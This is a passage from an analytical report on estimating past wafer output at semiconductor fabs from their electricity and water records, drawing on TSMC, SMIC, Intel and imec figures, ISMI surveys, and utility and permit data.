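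EPRI's pilot studies found that tools drew far less power than their makers' stated maximum, so adding up the rated power of the installed tools would not give the base load. The studies also found that about 20% of the tools used 80% of the tool energy, so an inspector could learn a lot by measuring a fairly small number of machines, first idle and then processing wafers.

### What happens when output falls

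Chen, Gautam and Weig, McKinsey consultants who had analysed fabs at several companies, wrote in *Bringing energy efficiency to the fab* (2013) that energy costs stay relatively stable when production drops, because the fab has to maintain the same environment however many chips it makes. They gave no figures for a particular fab. The Infineon data are consistent with this. Over the period Ehm and colleagues studied, wafer output rose slightly while total energy use fell slightly, which they attributed to improvements in the efficiency of the fixed load.

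The 2023 downturn provides a rough test of whether TSMC's electricity use follows its output. TSMC's sales fell by 4.5% that year, but its energy use, 94% of it grid electricity, rose by 10.5%, from 80.7 to 89.2 million gigajoules, according to TSMC's *Sustainability Accounting Standards Board Index*. Sales are a poor substitute for wafer counts because prices and products change. The index lists "total production" of about 15, 16 and 17 million wafers for 2022 to 2024, but the steady rise despite lower sales in 2023 suggests that these figures are closer to capacity than to wafers made. TSMC was also expanding, and its 3 nm process was in its second year of volume production. The power needed for new capacity probably outweighed any saving from running older capacity less.

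Wafer shipments fell more sharply at UMC, a smaller Taiwanese chip maker, dropping by roughly 27% in 2023, according to the results call transcript in StatementDog's *聯華電子 (UMC) 2023 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. If UMC's fabs had been nearly full in 2022, a base load of 70–90% would imply a fall in electricity use of only 3–8%. Even that might not show up in the company's annual total, because UMC was bringing a new section of its Tainan fab into production at the same time. Monthly records from a single established fab would be a much better test than company totals.

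### When the base load itself changes

The owner of a new fab usually gets the clean room running first, then brings in tools over months or years, and each tool adds its own idle power, pumps and cooling. Electricity use and output rise together, which looks like the straight line in the model, but much of the added electricity use comes from a growing E₀.

In the earlier example of a 1 TWh fab, the base load of 700 GWh might consist of 300 GWh for the building and 400 GWh for the idle power of a full set of tools. In an early year, the fab has a fifth of its tools, all fully used. It processes 120,000 wafers and uses 440 GWh: 300 for the building, 80 for the tools' idle power and 60 for the wafers. Once complete, it processes 600,000 wafers and uses 1,000 GWh. An analyst who fitted a line to those two years would calculate 1,167 kWh for each extra wafer, more than twice the true marginal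 figure of 500 kWh. If output then fell to 300,000 wafers, the fab would still use 850 GWh, and the analyst would estimate its output at about 470,000.

A company's energy use can rise while its output falls when it is starting up new factories. In 2015, Intel's total energy use rose by 10% and its energy use per unit of production by 13% as new factories started up, according to a company report quoted in a reader's comment beneath the Semiconductor Engineering article. Together, these figures imply that output fell by nearly 3%.

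An analyst can partly correct for this by using a dated list of tool installations to estimate a separate base load for each stage of the fab's growth. Separate meters for the tools and the building would also help, but Chen and colleagues found that many fabs had a single power meter for the whole clean room.

The base load can also fall without any change in output. Chen and colleagues found that most exhaust systems were moving 20–50% more air than the equipment required, and that fabs could typically cut their energy costs by 20–30%, about half of it by managing the plant better. In the example with a 70% base load, halving the fab's output would reduce its electricity use by 15%, while an efficiency programme could reduce it by 20% without changing output.

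## How much electricity a wafer takes

Published figures for the electricity needed to make a 300 mm wafer range from about 500 kWh, for memory chips around 2010, to about 2,300 kWh for the most advanced processors. With 100 GWh, a fab could make about 190,000 wafers at the lower figure and 43,000 at the higher one. Much of this gap comes from differences between the chips. But fabs making similar chips also use different amounts of electricity per wafer, and one company's average rose by almost half in a year.

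### Wafers, square centimetres and mask layers

The most direct unit is kWh per wafer, but it is only a fair comparison between wafers of the same size. Many older fabs use 200 mm wafers, which have less than half the area of 300 mm ones. Using kWh per square centimetre avoids this problem. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres, so 1 kWh per square centimetre equals about 707 kWh per wafer.

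Neither unit allows for how many times the wafer goes through the fab's machines. The electrical utilization index (EUI) does, because it divides a fab's annual electricity by the wafer area it produced and also by the average number of mask layers. To convert it back into electricity per 300 mm wafer:

kWh per wafer = EUI × 707 × mask layers

Chip makers often publish kWh per wafer per mask layer, which for 300 mm wafers is 707 times the EUI. imec (2022), a Belgian research institute for chip-making technology, considers the wafer and the mask layer the natural units for manufacturers, and the working die or square centimetre the natural units for companies that buy chips.

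Hu, Xu and colleagues (2010) surveyed four Taiwanese fabs making DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, and took measurements on site. In *Characterization of energy use in 300 mm DRAM (Dynamic Random Access Memory)*, they report 0.743 kWh per square centimetre and an EUI of 0.0272 kWh per mask layer per square centimetre. That works out to 525 kWh per wafer, or 19.2 kWh for each of about 27 mask layers.

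A fab that also used 19.2 kWh per mask layer, but made wafers with 60 layers, would use about 1,150 kWh per wafer. An analyst who applied the DRAM fabs' 525 kWh per wafer would estimate that it had made more than twice as many wafers as it really had. Hu and colleagues found that the EUI gave more consistent comparisons between fabs than electricity per square centimetre alone.

The EUI still weights every mask layer equally, although some take more electricity than others. According to imec, an EUV machine draws about ten times as much power as older lithography machines, but it can print in one exposure a pattern that would otherwise take a long series of steps. If a fab replaces three masks that take 20 kWh each with one EUV mask that takes 60 kWh, the wafer needs the same amount of electricity, but its average per mask layer goes up. An analyst comparing a fab before and after it adopted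 EUV could mistake this increase for a loss of efficiency.

### What the ISMI surveys found

Even after allowing for mask layers, fabs vary widely in how much electricity they use per unit of output. Pillai's 2011 analysis of the ISMI surveys used 27 observations: 13 from 1997, nine from 2007 and five from 2011. The least efficient fab used more than five times as much electricity per unit as the most efficient, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.45.

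Part of this spread reflects progress over time. The average EUI fell by about two-thirds between 1997 and 2011, but electricity per square centimetre of wafer stayed roughly constant. Fabs used less electricity for each layer but put more layers on each wafer.

Taken literally, those two averages would mean the number of layers per wafer had tripled, which is probably too much. Some of the newer, more efficient fabs did not report their output in square centimetres, so the two averages don't cover quite the same fabs. The surveys also didn't name the fabs, and different fabs took part each time, so Pillai could not follow any one fab from year to year.

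He did find a strong relationship between a fab's output and its efficiency. If Q is annual output, measured in mask layers times square centimetres, and K is a constant, the fitted curve is:

EUI = K × Q^(−0.445)

Total electricity use is the EUI (electricity per unit of output) multiplied by output, Q, so it rises with Q to the power 0.555. A fab with twice the output of another typically used about 26% less electricity per unit and 47% more in total.

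The curve compares different fabs, so it doesn't show how much more electricity a single fab would need to double its output. On the Infineon estimates, a half-full fab that doubled its output by filling its existing machines would need only about 5–18% more electricity, because of its base load. A company that doubled its output by building an identical second fab would need 100% more.

The larger producers in the surveys also tended to have newer technology. To separate the two effects, Pillai added the size of the smallest features each fab could make, a stand-in for its process node. Only 21 observations included feature size. The exponent on output weakened from −0.445 to −0.290 and was significant only at the 10% level, while feature size was not significant. On its own, feature size had explained about 65% of the variation in EUI. Newer technology and higher output were so closely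 correlated that the data could not show which mattered more.

The weaker estimate has a large standard error, with a 95% range for the exponent of roughly −0.63 to 0.05. A fab with twice the output of another on similar technology might therefore use anywhere from 30% more electricity to slightly more than twice as much.

The method probably makes the effect of output look stronger than it is. Pillai calculated each fab's EUI by dividing its electricity use by its output, then compared EUI with output. A fab that overstated its production would appear both larger and more efficient, and such errors would steepen the curve.

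Wafer diameter, the fab's age and its floor area also correlated with EUI, but none remained significant once Pillai included feature size. He had no data on outdoor temperature, product type or the price of electricity, and suggested that each might explain some of the remaining differences.

To estimate output from electricity, an analyst would have to use the curve in reverse, which makes errors larger. Output rises with electricity to the power 1.8 (one divided by 0.555), so an electricity figure that was 10% too high would make the output estimate about 19% too high. Differences between fabs that the curve does not explain would add further error.

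### Estimates by process node

The ISMI surveys ended before the nodes now used for AI accelerators existed. For those nodes, the most detailed public figures come from a model that imec presented in 2020. The model multiplies each machine's average power by the time a wafer spends there, then adds up the results for every step in the process. It uses data from imec's own 300 mm fab and from equipment suppliers.

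A 2 nm wafer takes an estimated 3.46 times as much electricity as a 28 nm wafer. The newer process has more steps, more layers of metal wiring and more patterns that the fab must make in several passes. More recent modelling described in Semiconductor Digest (2025) still shows energy per wafer rising with each node.

Greenpeace's *Appendix A. Methodology*, part of a study of the electricity used to make AI chips, lists values per square centimetre from imec's 2020 conference paper. They cover both the process tools and supporting equipment such as cooling and vacuum pumps. Multiplying by 707 gives the electricity per wafer:

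| Node as labelled by Greenpeace | kWh per square centimetre | kWh per 300 mm wafer |
|---|---:|---:|
| 28 nm | 0.943 | 670 |
| 20 nm | 1.146 | 810 |
| 14 nm | 1.134 | 800 |
| 10 nm | 1.465 | 1,040 |
| 8 nm (EUV) | 1.639 | 1,160 |
| 7 nm (EUV) | 2.098 | 1,480 |
| 6 nm | 2.767 | 1,960 |
| 5 nm | 2.871 | 2,030 |
| 3 nm | 3.273 | 2,310 |

The labels on the last few rows may be wrong. The 3 nm figure is 3.47 times the 28 nm figure, almost exactly the increase that imec reported between 28 nm and 2 nm. Later slides from imec (2024) put the carbon footprint of a 3 nm wafer at 1,941 kg, of which 53% appears to come from electricity, at 0.509 kg per kWh. That implies about 2,020 kWh per wafer, which matches the 5 nm row rather than the 3 nm row.

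If the last three rows are each off by one node, a 5 nm wafer takes about 1,960 kWh and a 3 nm wafer about 2,030 kWh. The error would hardly matter for 5 nm, where the two readings differ by 4%, but the table's figure for 3 nm would be 14% too high.

All these values describe a typical process rather than any company's actual fab. Applied Materials' example of a fab that uses about 1,670 kWh per wafer is in the same range, but it is an illustration that uses round numbers, so it doesn't confirm the model.

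Two fabs at the same node can also use different lithography methods. imec calculated that, for the finest wiring layers, an EUV machine uses more electricity per wafer than older machines if it processes fewer than 110 wafers an hour. The older machines need quadruple patterning to print such fine lines. Export controls prevent Chinese fabs from buying EUV machines, so an estimate for a 7 nm process with EUV may not suit a Chinese fab making similar chips without it.

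There is less evidence for memory. Greenpeace's analyst estimated that HBM takes about 1,040 kWh per wafer by applying the 10 nm figure for logic chips. He reasoned that current DRAM belongs to the 10 nm class and cited research suggesting that different types of chip need similar amounts of electricity at a similar node. His figure is about twice what Hu and colleagues found in 2010. Both could be right for their time, since memory has become more complex, but the newer figure is an assumption rather than a measurement.

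The HBM makers Samsung and SK Hynix don't appear to publish their electricity use per wafer or per mask layer, so analysts have no company figure to check the HBM estimate against.

### What TSMC and SMIC report

TSMC and SMIC, China's largest chip maker, publish their average electricity use per mask layer. TSMC's figures, from its *2024 Sustainability Report* and *2025 Sustainability Report*, are for 300 mm wafers. SMIC counts in 200 mm wafers, and its *2025 Annual Report* treats one 300 mm wafer as 2.25 of them. The last column below uses that ratio to convert SMIC's figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 to 300 mm wafers.

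| Year | TSMC, kWh per 300 mm mask layer | SMIC, kWh per 200 mm mask layer | SMIC, converted to 300 mm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 26.7 | – | – |
| 2021 | 25.9 | – | – |
| 2022 | 27.7 | – | – |
| 2023 | 40.5 | 13.19 | 29.7 |
| 2024 | 37.1 | 12.08 | 27.2 |
| 2025 | 34.7 | 11.15 | 25.1 |

These are company-wide averages, so they mix old and new nodes. TSMC's figure also covers its research centre and its subsidiaries in China, Japan and the United States. TSMC used 38% more electricity per mask layer than SMIC in 2025, but this doesn't show that SMIC's fabs are more efficient, because TSMC makes far more of the most advanced chips, whose layers tend to need more processing.

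An analyst would need to know the number of layers to convert TSMC's average of 34.7 kWh per layer into electricity per wafer. A wafer with 40 layers would take about 1,390 kWh, and one with 80 layers about 2,780 kWh. These estimates hold only if the wafer's layers take about as much electricity, on average, as TSMC's average layer.

Another approach is to divide TSMC's total electricity use by its wafer capacity. The Alliance for Water Stewardship's *TSMC Hsinchu Fab5 Fab12A Certification Report* (2025) puts that capacity at more than 16 million 300 mm equivalent wafers in 2024. TSMC used about 25.6 TWh of electricity that year, or roughly 1,600 kWh for each wafer it could have made. It probably made fewer wafers than that, so the figure per wafer produced would be higher.

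### The jump in 2023

TSMC's electricity use per mask layer rose by 46% between 2022 and 2023. Dividing the company's total electricity use by its average per layer gives roughly 760 million layers processed in 2022 and 570 million in 2023. Output measured in layers therefore seems to have fallen by about a quarter, while total electricity use rose by 10%. The calculation assumes that both figures cover the same sites, but it is a better guide to production in the downturn than the 4.5% fall in sales.

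An analyst who knew TSMC's total electricity use for 2023 but used the 2022 average would have estimated about 840 million layers, which is 46% too many. Output would have appeared to grow in a year when it fell sharply.

Idle capacity probably explains much of the jump. If TSMC's fabs were nearly full in 2022 and 70–90% of their electricity was base load, a 25% drop in output would by itself have raised electricity per layer by 23–30%. TSMC's expansion and its new 3 nm process may account for the rest. TSMC cited low utilization in 2023 as a main reason the carbon footprint of wafers from its older nodes had risen since 2020.

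SMIC's recent figures show the same effect in reverse. Its electricity use per layer fell by 7.7% in 2025, while its capacity utilization rose by 8 percentage points to 93.5%, according to The Standard's *SMICs profit surges 39pc last year* (2026). With a base load of 70–90%, the higher utilization would account for a fall of 6–8%, so SMIC's machines may not have become any more efficient.

### Matching the figure to the node, year and fab

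Electricity per layer also changes within a single node as the fab gains experience. TSMC tracks how many mask layers each process completes per kWh, compared with that process's first year of volume production. It aims to double this efficiency after five years. Its 3 nm process was already 1.5 times as efficient in what the company counts as the second year, so each layer took a third less electricity.

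The 5 nm process improved more slowly. Chao (2026) points out in *TCAN Welcomes TSMC's More Ambitious Net-Zero Pathway* that by its fifth year the process was 1.6 times as efficient as in its first, short of the target. It reached 1.8 times in the sixth year. In one of the years in between, it was no more efficient than when it started.

A single figure for a node is hard to use because the electricity needed per wafer falls over the years of production. If a 5 nm wafer took 2,000 kWh in the first year, one with the same number of layers would have taken only about 1,100 kWh by the sixth. If 2,000 kWh was instead the figure for the sixth year, the first-year figure would have been 3,600 kWh. We can't tell from imec's estimates where in this range a particular year at TSMC would fall.

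Some of the improvement comes from changes that don't affect how wafers are made. TSMC keeps backup gas-treatment units at 700–1,000°C in case the main ones fail. In 2025 it finished installing a sleep mode on 2,444 of them, which it says saved 85 GWh. The company reported total new savings of about 900 GWh that year, or 3% of its electricity use. If a fab saved 3% every year, an analyst using a conversion factor from five years earlier would underestimate its output by about 14%.

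The best conversion factor would therefore come from the same fab in the same year, when it was making the same products. If no such figure exists, one from the same fab in a neighbouring year is probably better than an industry average for the node, provided the fab was running at a similar share of capacity with similar equipment. The analyst would still need to adjust that figure for any change in the number of mask layers.

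TSMC must have much of this information, because it needs the electricity use and output of each process to calculate its efficiency ratios, but it publishes only the ratios. Chao, research director of the Taiwan Climate Action Network, wants the company to report every node's capacity and electricity use per unit to Taiwan's energy regulator and state power utility. He wants to improve forecasts of electricity demand, but the same figures would let an analyst estimate a fab's past wafer output from its electricity use much more accurately.

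## What water use adds

A fab rinses its wafers repeatedly as it builds up each mask layer, so its water use ought to rise with its output. But TSMC's published figures suggest that water and electricity records are often misleading for the same reasons, which limits how well an analyst can use one to check the other. In 2023, for example, TSMC's electricity use rose although its output fell by about a quarter, and its water records would have been misleading too.

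### From the mains to the drain

Most of the water TSMC uses arrives as tap water, which is far too impure to use on wafers. The fab purifies it with membranes, activated carbon and ion-exchange resins, and the tools use the resulting ultrapure water to wash off chemicals and particles. TSMC separates the used water by contaminant into 39 drainage systems, including ones for hydrofluoric acid, polishing waste and copper.

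The fab cleans some of these streams and sends them back to be purified again. It can also reuse water where purity matters less, such as in cooling towers or in the scrubbers that wash harmful gases out of the exhaust air. The rest goes through the fab's own treatment plant and then, at TSMC's Taiwanese sites, to the wastewater plant of the surrounding science park.

Water use for rinsing depends most directly on the number of wafers and mask layers. Scrubber water use depends more on how much air the fab blows out, which changes little from day to day. Cooling towers remove the fab's heat by evaporating water, so they use more in hot weather and when the tools draw more power. In humid weather, the air conditioning condenses water out of the incoming air, and TSMC collects and reuses it.

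### Intake, consumption and discharge

Water intake is the fresh water a fab draws from outside, and discharge is the wastewater it sends away. Consumption is the water that does not return, mainly because it evaporates, so it is roughly intake minus discharge. *Not All Water Consumption Is Equal* (Wu, Hua and Ding, 2025) draws the same distinction but calls intake "withdrawal".

Strictly, water consumption is intake minus discharge, but companies often use the term differently. In TSMC's reports, water consumption per mask layer means tap water taken in. The company took in 109 million cubic metres of tap water in 2024, or 129 million including reclaimed water (treated wastewater from plants outside the fabs), according to TSMC's *2024 Annual Report*. It discharged 86 million, so it consumed about 43 million in the strict sense. An analyst who divided that 43 million by intake per wafer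 would count only a third of the wafers.

Researchers can also confuse water intake with consumption. Wu and colleagues put Intel's worldwide annual consumption at 9.6 million cubic metres, but give 18.2 million for a single Intel site in Oregon. The Oregon figure is probably the site's intake.

*From Silicon Shield to Carbon Lock-in* (Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues, 2022) collects water figures from the sustainability reports of 16 Taiwanese electronics manufacturers. It warns that the reports often don't clearly distinguish water use from net consumption, and that companies sometimes revise old figures. In its data, the memory maker Winbond's water use fell by two-thirds in 2018, while that of GlobalWafers, which makes blank wafers, rose almost sevenfold in 2016. Changes this large seem more likely to reflect changes in what the companies counted than changes in production.

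### Water per wafer

TSMC's annual water use in Taiwan rose from 34 to 58 million cubic metres (71%) between 2015 and 2019, while UMC's rose only from 13.8 to 14.8 million (7%). These totals don't show how much of TSMC's increase came from making more wafers and how much from using more water per wafer.

The second cause must have mattered in 2019, at least. TSMC shipped 10.1 million wafers that year, down from 10.8 million in 2018, but its water use rose from 51 to 58 million cubic metres. Water use per wafer shipped therefore rose from 4.7 to 5.7 cubic metres. (These per-wafer figures are slightly low, because they count wafers from overseas fabs but not the water those fabs used.) TSMC was then preparing to start volume production at 5 nm. In 2020, shipments rose by 23% to 12.4 million, according to TSMC's *2020 Annual Report*, and water use rose almost as much, by 22%.

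TSMC's sustainability reports give more detail from 2020 and include its subsidiaries. The number of mask layers in this table is tap water use divided by the company's figure for litres per layer.

| Year | Mask layers (millions) | Tap water (million m³) | Discharge (million m³) | Electricity (TWh) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 600 | 77.3 | 51.8 | 16.1 |
| 2021 | 690 | 82.8 | 55.1 | 18.1 |
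| 2022 | 760 | 104.6 | 70.9 | 21.1 |
| 2023 | 570 | 101.0 | 76.0 | 23.2 |
| 2024 | 680 | 109.2 | 86.0 | 25.6 |
| 2025 | 830 | 127.1 | 97.7 | 28.8 |

TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) puts shipments at 12.9 million wafers in 2024 and 15.0 million in 2025. Between 2020 and 2025, shipments rose by 21%, total mask layers by 38% and tap water intake by 64%. Total water intake, including reclaimed water, nearly doubled to about 150 million cubic metres. Intake per wafer shipped rose from 6.2 to 10 cubic metres, or from about 9 to 14 litres per square centimetre. More complex chips explain only part of this increase, since the average number of mask layers per wafer rose only from roughly 49 to 55.

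TSMC's 2024 water intake was about 10 cubic metres per wafer shipped, but the figure would be about 8 if the intake were divided by the company's capacity of more than 16 million wafers.

New fabs account for much of the increase. TSMC attributes about 20% of its tap water use in 2025 to fabs that were still qualifying their processes before production. Without them, it would have used 122 litres per mask layer, slightly less than in 2020, instead of 153. Like electricity use, water use has a base load, and a company building fabs quickly has to supply it at several sites before they ship anything.

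Individual fabs vary even more. TSMC's *Alliance for Water Stewardship (AWS) Report* compares each fab's water use per mask layer in 2025 with an earlier year, usually its first year of mass production. It had fallen by 65% at one Tainan fab and risen by 51% at another. An analyst who used the earlier figures to estimate 2025 output would get about a third of the true output at the first fab and one and a half times the true output at the second.

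### How reuse hides output

Suppose making a wafer takes 10 cubic metres of water and the fab reuses 70% of it. The other 3 cubic metres have to come from outside. If the fab raises its reuse rate to 85%, it needs only 1.5 cubic metres of fresh water per wafer, so it can double its output with no change at the meter. Ignoring cooling and other uses:

wafers = intake ÷ [u × (1 − r)]

Here u is the water each wafer needs and r is the reuse rate. Errors in r matter more as r rises. An error of one percentage point changes the estimate by about 3% at a reuse rate of 70%, about 7% at 85%, and about 10% at 90%.

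TSMC already operates in this sensitive range. Its average recycling rate for process water rose from 85.7% in 2022 to 90.3% in 2023, then fell to 86.2% by 2025. The 2023 rise cut the fresh share of process water from 14.3% to 9.7%, or by about a third.

The published recycling rate may also be the wrong one for the formula. In 2024 TSMC recycled 285 million cubic metres of water and took in 129 million, so recycled water made up 69% of the total, but the company's rate for process water was 88%. The fresh share is therefore 31% by the first measure and 12% by the second. Using the wrong one would change the wafer estimate by a factor of about 2.6.

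Reclaimed water causes a similar problem because it may be metered separately from tap water. TSMC says reclaimed water reduced tap water use at its Tainan fabs by 31% in 2024. An analyst with only those fabs' tap water records could mistake the switch to reclaimed water for a fall in production.

### The 2021 drought

No typhoons reached Taiwan in 2020, and the resulting drought led the government to restrict water use in 2021. TSMC hired hundreds of water trucks, according to Roussilhe and colleagues. TSMC said in 2024 that its drought plan is to cut water use by 7–20% and bring in trucks once the government starts reducing supplies to industry.

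TSMC processed about 15% more mask layers that year than in 2020 but used only 7% more tap water, so tap water per layer fell by about 7%. It had forecast that it would ship 13–14 million wafers, 5–13% more than in 2020, so the drought doesn't seem to have disrupted its plans much.

This is a weak test, because annual totals could hide a dip in production during the driest months. But it shows that a fab company can save a noticeable amount of water without making fewer wafers over the year. At a single fab, the saving could look larger, since trucked water doesn't pass through the mains meter.

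An analyst who applied the 2020 figure for water per layer to 2021, a drought year, would have underestimated output by only 7%. Applying the 2021 figure to 2022 would have overestimated output by about 15%, because tap water use rose by 26% while the number of layers rose by only about 10%.

### Whether water is independent evidence

An estimate of TSMC's 2023 output based on the previous year's tap water use per layer is 28% too high. The equivalent estimate from electricity is 46% too high, so using water looks like a useful improvement.

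But much of that improvement came from the switch to reclaimed water. Total intake in 2023 was 114 million cubic metres, 13 million of it reclaimed. Even if the two reclamation plants that started supplying TSMC in 2022 had delivered 15,000 cubic metres a day for that whole year, total intake would still have risen in 2023. An estimate based on total intake would have been roughly 40% too high, and one based on discharge 43% too high. Averaging either with the electricity estimate would hardly have helped.

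Idle capacity and new fabs probably affected both records. TSMC missed its 2024 target for water per layer and blamed capacity utilization that had not yet stabilized.

Cooling links water use to electricity use even more directly, because the fab's electricity ends up as heat, and a kilowatt-hour of heat can evaporate about 1.5 litres of water. TSMC's water consumption (intake minus discharge) was 1.6 litres per kWh in 2020 and 1.7 in 2024, but its consumption per mask layer rose by about half over the same period. A record of the water a fab evaporates may therefore be little more than a second, less accurate record of its electricity use.

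In data from the wider industry, Roussilhe and colleagues found that both water and electricity use were strongly correlated with Taiwan's chip production between 2015 and 2020. But any quantities that all grow over six years will correlate. The 16 companies in the data also include makers of displays and circuit boards, which the production index leaves out. In 2020, chip production rose by 28%, while the companies' water and electricity use each rose by 11%, so an analyst using either record would have underestimated the growth in production by the same amount.

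Some errors affect mainly electricity or mainly water. Recycling and droughts change water intake much more than electricity use, while EUV machines and more efficient pumps mainly change electricity use. Water is also useful when the electricity record is in doubt. A fab that ran its own generators would still need water. A government that falsified the electricity records would also have to falsify the water supplier's and wastewater plant's records to match, and different organisations usually hold these.

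### Discharge and ultrapure water

Discharge has some advantages over intake as a proxy for chip output. It includes used tap, reclaimed and trucked water, and excludes water that evaporates from the cooling towers. But recycling reduces both discharge and intake, and in the 2023 figures discharge rose while output fell.

The chemicals in the wastewater might be more informative than its volume. Fabs use a chemical called TMAH to develop the printed pattern on many mask layers, so the amount they use should depend on how many layers they process. Recycling the rinse water would not change that amount. The TMAH might not all reach the drain, though, because TSMC now recovers and reuses some of it.

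Ultrapure water use tracks production more closely than intake or discharge does. If a wafer needs 10 cubic metres for rinsing, the tools draw 10 cubic metres whether the water is fresh or recycled, so the estimate doesn't depend on the reuse rate. The analyst would need the fab's records of how much water its tools drew, rather than how much its purification plant circulated.

Even that figure might not follow output closely. Dividing the volume of water TSMC reports recycling by its recycling rate gives a rough estimate of its total process water. This comes to about 330 litres per mask layer in both 2020 and 2022, but about 550 in 2023 and 450 in 2025. Water running through idle tools could explain why total use didn't fall in 2023, but not why it rose by about a quarter. New fabs may explain the rise, or TSMC may have changed what it counts as recycled. To separate these causes, inspectors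 would need flow records for each fab, and ideally a measurement of how much water its tools use when idle.

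## Where records of past electricity and water use can be found

The company that runs a fab holds the most detailed records of its electricity and water use, but it may have a reason to hide its output. Utilities, governments and park authorities hold other records, in which each figure usually covers a longer period or a larger area. The table lists the records roughly from most to least detailed. Its intervals and dates are typical and vary by country and company.

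| Record | Who holds it | How often | What it covers | How far back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meters inside the fab | Fab owner | Seconds to hours | A machine, system or building | To the meter's installation, if the owner kept the data |
| Billing meters | Utility; the fab also has the bills | 15–60 minutes for large electricity users; monthly for bills | One supply connection | Perhaps a few years for short intervals, longer for bills |
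| Substation and grid data | Grid operator | Seconds to an hour | Everyone supplied from that point | Varies |
| Industrial-park statistics | Park authority | Monthly or yearly | All the park's tenants | Often many years |
| National industry statistics | Government or national utility | Monthly or yearly | A whole industry | Often decades |
| Company reports | Public | Yearly | The company, sometimes each site | Often to the mid-2010s |
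| Permits and environmental assessments | Regulators, often public | Once per project or renewal | Planned use at a site | As long as the regulator keeps them |

### Meters inside the fab

To estimate output, an analyst would ideally know how much electricity the process tools, chillers and air handling each used, and how much water the tools used. Submeters, which measure the supply to one machine, system or building, can provide these figures, but the McKinsey consultants found that many fabs have too few of them.

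All of Intel's factories are certified under ISO 50001, an international standard for energy management, according to Intel's *2025-26 Corporate Responsibility Report*. The standard requires a company to monitor its main uses of energy, so certified fabs should have some internal records of energy use, though not necessarily for each tool.

Inspectors would also need the history of the submeters. If engineers moved a group of tools from one meter to another in 2023, the first meter would show a fall in consumption that had nothing to do with output.

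### Utility meters and substations

Large electricity customers usually pay partly for their peak demand, so the utility has to record their load over short intervals as well as the monthly total. These readings can show when a fab shut down for maintenance or started up new equipment. They are also likely to be accurate, because the customer would dispute an overcharge and the utility would try to recover an undercharge. Water meters often give only a monthly figure.

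The *Draft Environmental Assessment for Intel Ocotillo* (2024) lists the utilities that serve Intel's Ocotillo campus in Chandler, Arizona, where the company has made chips since the mid-1990s. Salt River Project supplies the electricity, Southwest Gas supplies the gas, and the city supplies the water and takes the wastewater. The CHIPS Program Office, a US government office, wrote the assessment while considering a subsidy for new equipment at the campus.

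Salt River Project recently built new 230-kilovolt lines and a dedicated substation for the campus. A meter there would measure only the campus's electricity use, so nobody would have to reconstruct the grid as Reeves did in the Urals. But the utility didn't complete the new supply until April 2024, and until then the campus depended on older 69-kilovolt lines. An analyst who had data only from the new substation could mistake the transfer of load from the older lines for a jump in production.

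The new lines can supply about 630 MW. At full production, the campus's three newest fabs would average a combined 350 MW or so. Older fabs on the site also need power, but utilities normally allow some spare capacity, so a connection's size gives only an upper limit on consumption.

Grid operators also record the flow of electricity through substations, often every few seconds. They use these readings to run the grid, not for billing, so the readings may be less accurate than a billing meter's. If a fab's substation also supplies a town or other factories, the analyst has to subtract their use, which adds error.

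### Park and industry statistics

Many of Taiwan's fabs are in science parks with dozens of tenants or more, so a park's total electricity or water use is most informative where one company dominates it. Totals for a whole water system are less useful. Roussilhe and colleagues report that TSMC's fabs in Hsinchu Science Park used 10.3% of the daily supply from two local reservoirs. If those fabs cut their water use by a fifth, the total taken from the reservoirs would fall by only about 2%.

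Taiwan's state power company, Taipower, publishes how much electricity it sells to makers of electronic components. In 2020 it sold them 50.7 TWh, or 18.7% of the country's electricity use. TSMC used 16.1 TWh that year, including its overseas subsidiaries, so it accounted for less than a third of the industry total. A 10% rise in TSMC's use would have raised that total by about 3%, and growth at a display maker could have done the same. These totals can track growth and decline in the industry, and Taiwan has a business index based on electricity use, but the totals can't show how much a single fab produced.

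### Company reports

Roussilhe and colleagues began with 60 Taiwanese electronics manufacturers. Only 30 had published environmental data, 20 gave separate figures for Taiwan, and 16 had data the researchers could use. Micron, which makes HBM, was among the companies that did not give separate figures for Taiwan.

The largest collection of company figures is probably the *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*, a public dataset from the European think tank interface. The 29 chip manufacturers it covers used 58,326 GWh of energy in 2015 and 145,595 GWh in 2024, about 2.5 times as much. These totals include fuels as well as electricity and aren't broken down by site.

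Some of the growth in such a dataset can come from better reporting. The companies' total emissions from electricity, calculated from the average emissions of their local grids, rose about sevenfold over the same period, much more than their energy use. More companies must therefore have started to report these emissions. Better reporting could also explain some of the rise in the energy total, though to a smaller degree.

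Intel publishes more detail than most chipmakers. Its latest report lists water use at each main site in 2025, including 10.9 million cubic metres at Leixlip in Ireland, 10.3 million at Ocotillo and 10.1 million at Ronler Acres in Oregon. It also gives each site's discharge and water source. Intel's *2021-22 Corporate Responsibility Report* has a similar table for 2021, so an analyst can compare the same site in different years.

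These tables are safer to use than figures that others have taken from them. For example, Wu and colleagues give 18.2 million cubic metres for an Intel site in Oregon, which is far more than the largest Oregon site took in during 2025.

The site tables don't include electricity. Intel refers readers to its Explore Intel website for environmental data by site, and Wu and colleagues got their energy consumption data for Intel's American fabs there.

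Emissions data don't help much in filling the gap. If a company reports emissions based on the local grid's average, an analyst can divide them by the grid's emissions per kWh to find the electricity used. But Intel's site table accounts for its renewable energy purchases, so it shows zero emissions from electricity for its fabs. Only 17 of the 29 companies in interface's dataset reported the grid-based figure in the latest year.

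Annual totals can also change when a company buys or sells a factory. Intel's electricity use fell from 9.64 TWh in 2021 to 9.01 TWh in 2022, according to its data file, and its freshwater intake fell by 24%. Part of both falls may come from the sale of its memory fab in Dalian, China, which Intel left out of its sustainability figures from 2022 onward. Intel also removed Dalian from its greenhouse gas figures for every earlier year, so an analyst should keep old editions of the reports along with the latest.

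### Permits and environmental assessments

A company usually has to estimate a new fab's consumption before it can build or equip it. The Ocotillo assessment breaks these estimates down by fab, which company reports rarely do:

| Fab | Electricity (GWh a day) | Water (million gallons a day) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fab 42 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Fab 52 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Fab 62 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

These are the maximum daily amounts the fabs should need at full production, not meter readings. At that rate, the two new fabs, 52 and 62, would use about 2.5 TWh a year. Intel's company-wide electricity use rose by only 0.56 TWh in 2025. Unless other sites cut back sharply, the new fabs were still far from full production, and treating the planned figure as actual consumption would have overstated their wafer output.

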